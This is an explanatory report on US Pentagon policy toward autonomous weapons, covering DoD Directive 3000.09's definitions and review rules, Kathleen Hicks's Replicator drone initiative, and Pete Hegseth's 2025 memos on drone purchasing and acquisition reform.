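# The Pentagon leadership's case for adopting autonomous systems quickly, from Kathleen Hicks to Pete Hegseth

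## What must happen before the US military can field an autonomous weapon?

Kathleen Hicks was the second-ranking civilian at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) from 2021 to 2025. Pete Hegseth has run the department since 2025. They served presidents of opposite parties, but both have argued that the military must adopt drones and other autonomous systems much faster. In 2023, Hicks launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Hegseth wants a new military command for such systems, which is supposed to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Critics worry about what will happen to the checks on weapons that choose their own targets. Senator Ruben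 Gallego (2026) raised this concern in a letter to Hegseth after the White House ordered a quick rewrite of the rules.

Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Hicks approved and which took effect on January 25, 2023. The Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026. The 2023 directive replaced a version from November 2012, which made the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty against them. As an internal order, the directive binds the armed services and the rest of the Pentagon but not the CIA, which has used its own armed drones.

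### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A missile that steers itself around mountains is not autonomous in this sense if a person chose its target.

The definition doesn't require AI either. Gregory Allen gave the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Harpy needs only traditional software to circle over a region for up to nine hours, wait for signals that match its onboard library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack it.

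A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets by itself, rank the ones the operator has selected, determine when to fire and guide itself to the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the selected target.

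The 2023 directive adds a definition of "specific target group" that prevents this category from being stretched by "selecting" a very large group. A particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships qualifies, but a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the directive. He led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

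The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can watch an attack and call it off before the damage becomes unacceptable. The weapon is still autonomous because it picks targets without waiting for anyone, but the supervision matters for the exemptions below.

Every weapon in either category must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who approves each attack. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said in a January 2023 briefing, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, 2023).

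Even officers have misunderstood the policy. In 2021 an Army colonel who handled requirements for counter-drone weapons said the policy required him to keep a human in the decision cycle. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote. The colonel also believed the policy prohibited uses of autonomy that it actually exempted from special review.

### The senior review

What the directive does impose is a procedure. Unless an exemption applies, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Pentagon calls this the senior review, and it comes on top of the ordinary process for buying weapons. The two rounds ask for different evidence:

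| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
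| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

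In the development round, the officials must also verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions from the operator. They check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets. In both rounds, weapons that use AI must fit the Pentagon's AI ethics principles.

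Formal development begins at a decision called Milestone B for the largest programs, and after the preliminary design review for others. Horowitz said the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as lab work, early prototypes and field experiments. "Fielding" excludes tests and exercises but includes any prototype that goes into operational use, however the Pentagon bought it.

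Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
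- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

Weapons exempt from the senior review still need testing, a legal review and the normal approvals, and program offices are supposed to document why the exemption applies.

An approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. An older weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs review, unless an exemption covers its new use. Developers retrain machine-learning software on new data as the battlefield changes, and Allen wrote in 2022 that an already formidable barrier might become insurmountable if each retraining set off a new review. Routine updates presumably do not "substantially" change a weapon, but the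 directive sets no threshold. A new working group of Pentagon staff can advise an office that asks whether its weapon needs review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials in the table requests it. Hicks held this power when she launched Replicator. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to tell Congress. The waiver covers only the review and its checklist, so the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply.

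### Three missions

Suppose the Army wants a flying munition with a camera and software that recognizes tanks.

In the simplest mission, an operator sees a tank on a screen, marks it and launches a munition. The munition follows the tank, times its dive and guides itself to the target. Because a person selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

Now the operator marks out an area on a map and tells the same munition to destroy any tank of one model that it finds there. This makes the munition an autonomous weapon system, because it chooses which tanks to attack and a model of tank is not a specific target group. It uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, so no exemption applies, and it needs approval before development and again before fielding. The boundary on the map doesn't exempt the munition from review, but it would count in its favor, because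 reviewers have to verify that attacks stay inside the intended area.

The third case is an interceptor that defends a staffed base against a wave of drones. It chooses which drones to shoot first, so it is autonomous, but an operator watches and can stop it. Because it is operator-supervised, shoots at equipment, and protects a staffed base from a fast attack, it falls under the base-defense exemption and needs no senior review. It would lose the exemption if the operator could no longer stop it, or if the Army sent it out to hunt the crews launching the drones.

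Whether a weapon needs review depends on the modes it is intended to have, not on how it is used in a particular flight. In the tank example, the whole system needs review if the Army intends the munition to have the search mode, even if most units will only ever fire it at tanks they have picked. The system doesn't need review if the Army leaves that mode out.

The word "intended" means that a weapon's classification depends on how it is meant to be used, not just on what its hardware can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is therefore used as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could be an autonomous one.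 Commanders are not allowed to switch such a weapon to an unapproved autonomous use without going through the review, but the weapon itself won't necessarily prevent them from doing so.

The distinction between the two tank missions can also become unclear during an attack. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the 2023 definition whether the drones may then search for each tank. The operator selected the formation, but the swarm now has to identify which tanks in the area belonged to it, which looks a lot like selecting targets.

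### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon presented the new text as a routine update. Department rules call for directives to be updated or cancelled within ten years, and Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. He described the edits as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Another official called the update "a clarification, not a major change" in the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Hicks tied it to both speed and caution, saying in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* that it would keep the United States ahead in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety".

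That description is fair for the core of the policy. The definition of an autonomous weapon, the human-judgment standard and the two rounds of approval barely changed. But several additions make the rules stricter. The 2012 version limited attacks in time, and the new one also limits them in geography. Scharre reads this to mean that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either. The rule on modified weapons is largely new, and so is the required paperwork that makes program offices ask whether their weapon needs review. Scharre writes that no paperwork prompted that question before 2023.

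Other changes go beyond "clarification" and loosen the rules. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons from senior approval only when they defended staffed bases or crewed platforms. Scharre reads it as requiring people on site who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base over a network from another location. It adds those that defend uncrewed vehicles, and for these it drops the condition that the attack be fast or massive. The Navy could now put a supervised Aegis, its automated air-defense system, on an uncrewed ship without the senior approval that the old directive would have required.

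Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He said that if a robot dog carrying supplies were given an autonomous cannon for self-defense, it could fight any tank formation it wandered near so long as it didn't target humans, although tanks usually have humans inside.

The Pentagon also deleted a 2012 sentence barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when the radio link failed. The deletion may matter less than it seems, since a weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous and would need review anyway.

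Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the flowchart and the working group were meant to give program managers a "green light" by showing them what they had to do. That isn't necessarily an accusation. If an officer responsible for counter-drone weapons wrongly thinks the policy forbids a weapon, clearer text will help him field it and see when he needs permission. Clearer rules can therefore serve both of Hicks's aims, but they don't show how strictly officials will apply them.

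### The argument over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch's first objection was that neither version of the directive makes clear what its central standard, an appropriate level of human judgment, means or who determines it. The group wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and on autonomous weapons that target people. The 2023 directive includes neither ban. It requires the senior review for autonomous weapons that target people, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review.

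US officials say the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The argument is strong for the interceptor at the base, because if a person had to approve each shot, a large enough wave of drones would get through and harm the people there. It is weaker for the munition that hunts one model of tank, because that task doesn't require a decision within seconds, and a commander might well have time to look at each tank. A standard loose enough to allow the interceptor gives little guidance on weapons like the munition, which cause most of the controversy.

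Pentagon officials also defended using the word "control" less often in the new text than in the old. One told civil-society groups at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was cleaner to keep to "judgment". The directive does not explain what it means by judgment, which makes this argument less persuasive.

The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the new one asks for "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch calls this wording weaker, and Scharre, who helped draft the 2012 directive, calls it softer. He also describes the waiver as an escape clause from the whole approval process and notes that a small edit widened it. The 2012 directive used "and" in its list of officials who could request a waiver, but the new one uses "or", so in theory a single official can now request one.

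Human Rights Watch's complaint about the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group argued that the definition covers only force against the wrong target and leaves out other harm to civilians. The official at the briefing replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The full definition in the 2023 directive also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", words missing from the group's quotation, so it still covers at least part of the harm the group feared.

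The directive sends foreign sales of autonomous weapons through the existing approval process and adds no new limits. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States no longer has exclusive control over a weapon once it is abroad. The group recorded no official reply to this point.

Because the standard is flexible, the reviewers' decisions determine what "appropriate" means, and the Pentagon doesn't publish them. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In January 2023 an official would not tell civil-society groups whether that was still true. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by October of that year officials had repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had been through the review or was due for one.

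## Why did Hicks want thousands of autonomous systems in two years, and what was delivered?

On August 28, 2023, seven months after the new directive took effect, Hicks told a defense industry conference in Washington that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough that losing many in combat is acceptable. She called the initiative Replicator and gave a more detailed speech about it on September 6. Hegseth was running the Pentagon when the 24 months ended. The officer who had directed Replicator said that troops had received hundreds of drones by the time he left in mid-2025, and that thousands more were on order.

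### The argument for mass

In the August speech, which the defense news site TWZ (2023) quoted, Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people". The United States would answer with mass of its own that would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat". The military would keep platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", such as carriers and fighter jets, and add others that are "small, smart, cheap, and many".

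Hicks cited Ukraine as evidence that commercial technology could help hold off a larger army. She named Starlink's satellite internet, commercial satellite images and the Switchblade, a small munition that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it.

Her last premise was that the Pentagon moves too slowly. It can produce promising prototypes, but many never reach mass production. Hicks said scaling up new technology "still feels quite elusive" and that Replicator would address that problem directly, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023).

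All of these premises support buying large numbers of cheap drones. Their support for autonomy is more uneven.

To counter China's mass, a military could add thousands of remote-controlled drones, but it would need thousands of pilots and radio links. T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, argued in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that autonomy is the only practical way to use that many drones at once. This is a good reason to let drones fly and coordinate by themselves, but a weaker one to let them choose targets, because an operator could still assign a whole swarm to a particular group of ships, an arrangement the 2023 directive would treat as semi-autonomous.

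The premise about mass is also open to question because China may well win a competition over the number of cheap drones. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and dominated the market for many of their parts. Hicks partly addressed this problem in her September speech, when she said these systems can help a determined defender stop a larger attacker. A defender that only has to make an invasion fail doesn't need as many drones as the attacker.

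The Ukrainian examples support the case for low cost and speed more than the case for autonomy, since none of the three needs a machine that selects its own targets. Hicks seemed to recognize this in a January 2024 interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, where she said that satellites had clearly proved useful in Ukraine but that autonomy was "a more mixed picture". T.S. Allen, Replicator's former director, said in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that skilled pilots were still flying most of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones by wire in August 2025. Those drones cost about $1,000 each, and a chip good enough to recognize the weak point of a tank would have doubled the price.

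Jamming is the best argument for autonomy. Hicks said the new systems should keep working when bandwidth is "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied". Hammes went further, arguing that the contest between drones and jammers leads logically to full autonomy, because an autonomous drone has no radio link to cut. Controlling drones by wire, as in Ukraine, also avoids jamming, but it is more practical along a front line than across the western Pacific. If a target can move after the link is lost, a drone may have to find it again by itself, which would bring it close to the directive's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

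The Pentagon's slowness would be an equally good reason to buy missiles or trucks faster, so it isn't an argument for autonomy. Hicks and Sherman's history shows that Pentagon leaders planned the reform before they chose a technology. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, proposed that senior leaders deliver one ambitious project quickly, so that the rest of the Pentagon would see it could be done. They called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing". Hicks then chose uncrewed systems because she had watched the armed services resist them for years, and because the US command in the Indo-Pacific wanted them.

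### "Always a human responsible"

Hicks promised that Replicator would follow the Pentagon's "responsible and ethical approach" to AI. She went further in September, saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*.

Hicks's statement is consistent with the use of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A commander who launches a munition to search for tanks in a marked area is responsible for the attack, even if the munition picks the tank.

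She also said that attritable autonomous systems and weapons are "not synonymous". Some of the systems would carry sensors or supplies, and she asked her audience to imagine solar-powered pods at sea and satellites "flung into space scores at a time". But she did not rule out autonomous weapons. In March 2024 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other organizations asked her and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to rule them out for Replicator. "This is no place for strategic ambiguity," they wrote. They also warned that swarms would be less predictable than single weapons.

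Hicks told an interviewer in January 2024 that safety and effectiveness "aren't trade-offs, they're one and the same". She has a point, because soldiers have no use for a drone that attacks the wrong thing, but testing takes time and Replicator had a deadline. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) quoted Brett Darcey, a vice president at the drone maker Shield AI, who thought it "dangerous" to design software for the Air Force's planned robotic wingman before the aircraft existed. Darcey said engineers would have to test the software until they trusted it, which was still years away.

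T.S. Allen was less worried, partly because the Pentagon's policy would still require human judgment. He also said that almost all current AI performs very poorly in situations unlike its training, and that such situations are common in war. He expected machines to take over more of the work of hitting a tank, so the human decision to send those machines would matter more.

### How Replicator worked

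Under Replicator, the armed services would nominate systems they were already developing, and the initiative would help them get these into production sooner. "Replicator is not a new program of record," Hicks said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), meaning that it would not have its own line in the budget. She also promised no new bureaucracy and no request for new money in fiscal 2024.

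Hicks led Replicator with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They chaired a steering group that met every quarter to match systems to needs and remove obstacles. In the usual process, a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each check a requirement in turn, and choosing systems can take one to two years. Replicator's staff got all three on the same secure call. The steering group first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first set of systems that December.

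The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology, ran Replicator's daily work. In April 2023, Austin had raised the office's status by making its director report directly to him, and he appointed Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, as director. Beck was already planning to focus the office on a few large problems. He joined the steering group and chaired a second group that met about once a month. Congress gave DIU $983 million for fiscal 2024, only part of which went to Replicator. Unusually, DIU could spend some of this money on either research or purchases.

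Aditi Kumar, Beck's deputy, said at Brookings that the services, not DIU, led the purchases, and the regional commands worked out how to use the drones. She said everyone did their usual job but "just did it faster and more collaboratively". She thought the Pentagon's habits would not have changed if DIU had tried to do everything itself.

The planners expected Replicator to cost about $1 billion over two years. They would take the first $500 million from existing budget lines or programs with unspent money, with Congress's approval where the law required it, and the rest from the fiscal 2025 budget. This plan assumed that Congress would pass budgets roughly on time, but it passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. In the 2024 legislation, Congress publicly acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman say the real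 amount was higher. A separate spending law in July 2025 included another $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman believe covered the missing second half.

Before the launch, the services approved a charter for the steering group that mentioned neither drones nor the name Replicator, because Hicks feared that officials would delay the idea or water it down. After the launch, she publicized the goal to deter China's leaders but kept most of the chosen systems secret to protect them from Chinese spies. That may have been sensible, but outsiders knew the target number and date and had almost no way to check progress. Hicks and Sherman now say that giving the total cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

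### What reached the troops

The first deliveries came in May 2024, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says*, but Hicks didn't say what had arrived or where. The Pentagon had named only one system by then, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600. When it announced a second set of systems that November, it had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors.

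At Brookings, T.S. Allen listed more of what Replicator had bought or sped up. The Army got Switchblades and two reconnaissance drones (Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100). The Marine Corps got Anduril's Altius-600, a munition that can circle while it waits for a target. Replicator also supported an Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper and sought new suppliers of uncrewed boats for the Navy. Allen thought the boats would prove most important and expected the Navy to have a fleet of them by the late 2020s, probably the world's largest.

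He also described a May 2025 visit from the commander of an Army brigade that had owned no modern drones a year earlier. The commander said the brigade's new drones had been among his most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff then spent about an hour listing what needed fixing.

The total number delivered is harder to establish. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Hicks said in August 2024 that Replicator was "on track" to field thousands of systems by the end of August 2025. She repeated this ten days before leaving office in January 2025. In June 2025, Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" the goal. Allen left at about the same time, when hundreds of systems had been delivered and thousands were on contract. "I count that as a win and sort of mission accomplished," he said.

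That count is generous, because Hicks had promised to field the systems by the deadline, not just order them. The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds of drones, though the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether it met the deadline, and that it may have reached the goal since. Thousands of drones may have arrived in the last weeks of the summer, but nobody has published evidence of this, and Replicator most likely missed its target by a wide margin.

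Software took longer than the drones. "We all went to hardware," Kumar said of the first months, although she came to see software as the real challenge. A commander needs software to direct thousands of drones. The Pentagon had plenty of data for training autonomous systems, but it was scattered across many offices, and the team spent about six months bringing it together. The second set of purchases placed more emphasis on communications and on software that lets different kinds of drones work together.

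In August 2025 Kumar said this work was "not there yet". Running more than about 30 systems at once is much harder than running fewer, and getting different types to cooperate is harder still. The Pentagon was still testing the software and "blowing up some boats" in the process. It also hadn't decided who would maintain software that all the services share.

Hicks had always meant to use the same method again. In September 2024 Austin chose defense against small drones as the focus of the second phase, Replicator 2, to protect the most important bases and concentrations of troops. In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into a new counter-drone task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

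### Did it change how the Pentagon buys?

Replicator reportedly had problems besides the missed target. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that several of the chosen drones had repeatedly failed in tests, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025). Current and former officials told The Washington Times that Replicator had sometimes been slowed by turf wars inside the Pentagon and by frustration among some established contractors who thought DIU favored Silicon Valley.

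Replicator's defenders answer that delivering drones was only part of its purpose. In her January 2024 interview, Hicks said she would judge success by whether the Pentagon met the goal on time and by whether it could use what it learned to move faster elsewhere, which she called "the real payoff". Kumar said at Brookings that the team had deliberately backed some new companies that might not reach large-scale production within two years, because the country would need their factories later. This is a reasonable way to build an industry, but it made the public deadline harder to meet.

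There is some evidence that the method worked. The team chose its first systems in about three months, and Congress helped find the money. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 spending law put another $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of systems Replicator had backed. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because the list of relevant budget lines is secret. The war in Ukraine was also pushing Congress and the services toward drones, so it is hard to say how much of that money Replicator brought in.

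Hegseth's Pentagon denies that Replicator was a model for its own reforms. In a statement to The Washington Times, it described the initiative as one of many cases in which the department "would go around the existing system", whereas Hegseth wants to change the system itself. New leaders have a reason to play down their predecessors' work, and Hegseth had praised Replicator to Congress a few months earlier. But the criticism has merit. Replicator moved quickly because two of the Pentagon's most senior officials removed obstacles for it, which they could not do for every program.

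Hicks and Sherman tell a similar story about Robert Gates, the defense secretary who rushed armored trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan to protect troops from roadside bombs. The trucks saved lives, but ordinary buying stayed slow after the emergency passed. Replicator showed that the Pentagon can choose systems and sign contracts quickly in peacetime. There is much less evidence that it changed how the Pentagon buys everything else, and most of it comes from people who ran the initiative.

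### The move to a new group

In 2025, Hegseth's Pentagon moved the whole Replicator portfolio from DIU to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command. Hegseth named Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan as the group's director. The group had less than two years to deliver, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting published by WJBC, an Illinois radio station.

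Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes this as the end of Replicator. But Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025, "It's alive. It's alive," as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). The name and the office were gone, but his forces were using the technology in simulations and live exercises. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the new group was working on larger, one-way attack drones, while a separate Hegseth campaign would buy small ones. Larger drones suit the Pacific better because they can fly farther.

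The group has not been much more open than Replicator was. Its next director, Marks (2026), told the Senate in March that "this model works" and that it had shortened development times. His written testimony, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, does not include the number of drones bought or delivered.

The group started with about $226 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon then asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, more than 50 times what Hicks planned to spend on Replicator's first phase. The 2027 request is also larger than the $52.8 billion the Pentagon requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

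## What did Hegseth's memos change?

Hicks removed obstacles for a few chosen systems, but Pete Hegseth set out to change the rules for everyone. In July 2025 he let colonels buy small drones themselves, and in November he abolished the process for setting requirements for new weapons. He has since promised hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2027, put one official in charge of most uncrewed systems and announced a new command for them. Most of this concerns cheap drones that a soldier flies by remote control, with much less about weapons that choose their own targets.

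### The case against caution

Hegseth made his argument in *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a Department of Defense memo of July 10, 2025. He wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries together built millions of cheap drones a year. He said US units lacked such drones because "the previous administration deployed red tape". He argued that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" because the technology was changing so fast.

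Hicks had also complained that the Pentagon was slow, but she paired speed with safety in her speeches. Hegseth told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion" on everything from budgets to arming drones.

Hegseth rescinded two purchasing memos, from 2021 and 2022. The first set procedures for carrying out a ban on certain foreign-made drones, and the second dealt with exceptions to policy for "Blue" drones, the Pentagon's name for approved ones. He could not rescind the ban, because Congress had passed it. The law still bars the military from buying Chinese drones and their most important parts, with narrow exceptions such as research and training.

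### What a colonel can now do

Under the memo, a colonel who commands an Army brigade can buy small drones, test them, train with them and authorize their operation, provided they comply with the law and stay off the Pentagon's networks. The drones can be commercial products, laboratory prototypes or ones the brigade's own soldiers built from legal parts. Navy captains, who hold the equivalent rank, have the same power. Neither can delegate it to a more junior officer.

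If the drone does well in tests and an American company makes it, the first general above her can approve a large purchase. The general can also certify it for the Blue List, the Pentagon's list of approved drones, parts and software. Any US military unit can then buy and fly it. Drones from permitted foreign countries, and unfamiliar American ones with complex supply chains, go to one of several agencies, which must respond within 14 days but can refuse. If the colonel wants to arm her drone, a weapons board must respond within 30 days, and it can also refuse.

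Hegseth also told the services to account for small drones as consumables rather than durable property, because they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". The change should make commanders more willing to crash them in training. He exempted small drones, "with few exceptions", from the services' airworthiness requirements and removed them from the joint minimum standards for training operators.

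The memo also covers what happens after purchase. Hegseth wanted units to update drone software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval, and to log data every day so engineers could retrain the drones' models overnight. The Pentagon would rate contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. It would track the drones' performance separately, through test results and user ratings on the Blue List.

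Hegseth also set two deadlines. Every squad was to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with combat units in the Indo-Pacific getting them first. The United States was to achieve "dominance" in small drones by the end of 2027, a goal he did not define.

### How much of the memo concerns autonomy

Only one of the colonels' new powers concerns autonomy. They may test small, non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the base commander. Hegseth gave them no equivalent power over lethal drones and left the 2023 directive in place, so a brigade that wanted the tank-hunting munition described earlier would still have to wait for the senior review.

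Nightly retraining matters more for autonomy than the memo's wording suggests, because engineers would especially want to retrain software that recognizes targets. Frequent retraining may also conflict with the directive's rule on modified weapons.

The Pentagon is separately developing machines with more autonomy. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) contrasts the memo's disposable drones with the Air Force's planned robotic wingman, which officials expected to cost $25 million to $30 million per aircraft. Once a pilot authorized it, the wingman would attack enemy interceptors and air defenses on its own. It would not be a consumable, and the colonels' new powers don't cover it.

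### What the critics asked

Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, thought the memo was about 25 years late. In *July 2025 Letter*, Aboulafia (2025) wrote that drone technology had been spreading to small units since the days of the Predator and that drone budgets had been strong for decades. He asked exactly which red tape had held drones back. The two rescinded memos are a partial answer, though Hegseth never showed how many purchases they had stopped.

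Aboulafia also asked where the money was. Hegseth had not named a sum in July, writing only that officials were looking into ways to pay. In December, the Pentagon said $1 billion would come from that summer's spending law.

Aboulafia's complaint that the guidance hardly mentioned training was less fair. Hegseth had ordered at least three national ranges for drone training, mock battles between drone units, and the use of drones in all major exercises by 2027. Aboulafia's complaint about doctrine, meaning how troops fight with the equipment, was better founded. In December Hegseth was still saying that he would "soon" discuss it with the services. The memo also doesn't address a question Aboulafia took from the analyst Byron Callan about what an infantry squad would leave behind to make room for its drones.

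Geography is a harder problem for the Pentagon. Hegseth had put Indo-Pacific units first, but Aboulafia wrote that battlefield drones have very short ranges and would be of marginal use in the Pacific. In the Pentagon's tests a year later, the long-distance models flew 15 kilometers. That range could help troops already fighting on an island, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. The larger drones the Pentagon wants for the Pacific belong to the group that took over Replicator, not to the squads.

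Aboulafia also relayed a warning from the defense journalist Vago Muradian that if field officers bought drones without firm guidelines, the military could end up with a "mish-mash" that complicated supply, communications and training. Hegseth's later decision to appoint a single manager suggests the risk was real.

### The November overhaul

On November 7, 2025, Hegseth told an audience at the National War College that the Pentagon's bureaucracy was an adversary that crushed new ideas and governed by five-year plans. He then said he had been reading, almost word for word, from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave on September 10, 2001, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*.

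The borrowed speech supported Hegseth's point that the problem was old, but it also gave listeners a reason to doubt that he would solve it. Moshe Schwartz (2026), a fellow at the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that previous leaders had tried some of the ideas in Hegseth's strategy and that others were already policy or in that year's defense authorization act.

Hegseth began changing how the Pentagon buys before the November memos. In March 2025 he made a faster purchasing route the preferred one for all software, including software inside weapons, and in April he ordered the Army to reform its purchasing. The November changes went further. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memos, on buying weapons, setting requirements and selling arms abroad.

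The requirements memo abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. Under JCIDS, the services wrote down what a new weapon had to do, and a council of senior officers checked the document before it became official. Hegseth said that approving a document often took more than 300 days, and that threats had changed by then.

In the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told the council that, as far as the law allows, it should stop checking the services' requirements. Each service now decides what it needs. The council instead ranks the military's most pressing shared problems every year. A new board directs money toward solving those problems, a new office runs experiments with industry, and a reserve fund pays for ideas that work.

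Program managers now answer to "portfolio acquisition executives", who each have authority over purchases for a group of related programs. These executives can accept a less capable weapon to get it sooner, and they can move money from a struggling program to a better one within the limits Congress sets. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* says they will also have direct authority over their contracting and testing staff. The Army had identified six such executives within a week, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025). The executives' scorecards will focus on how long they take to get weapons to troops.

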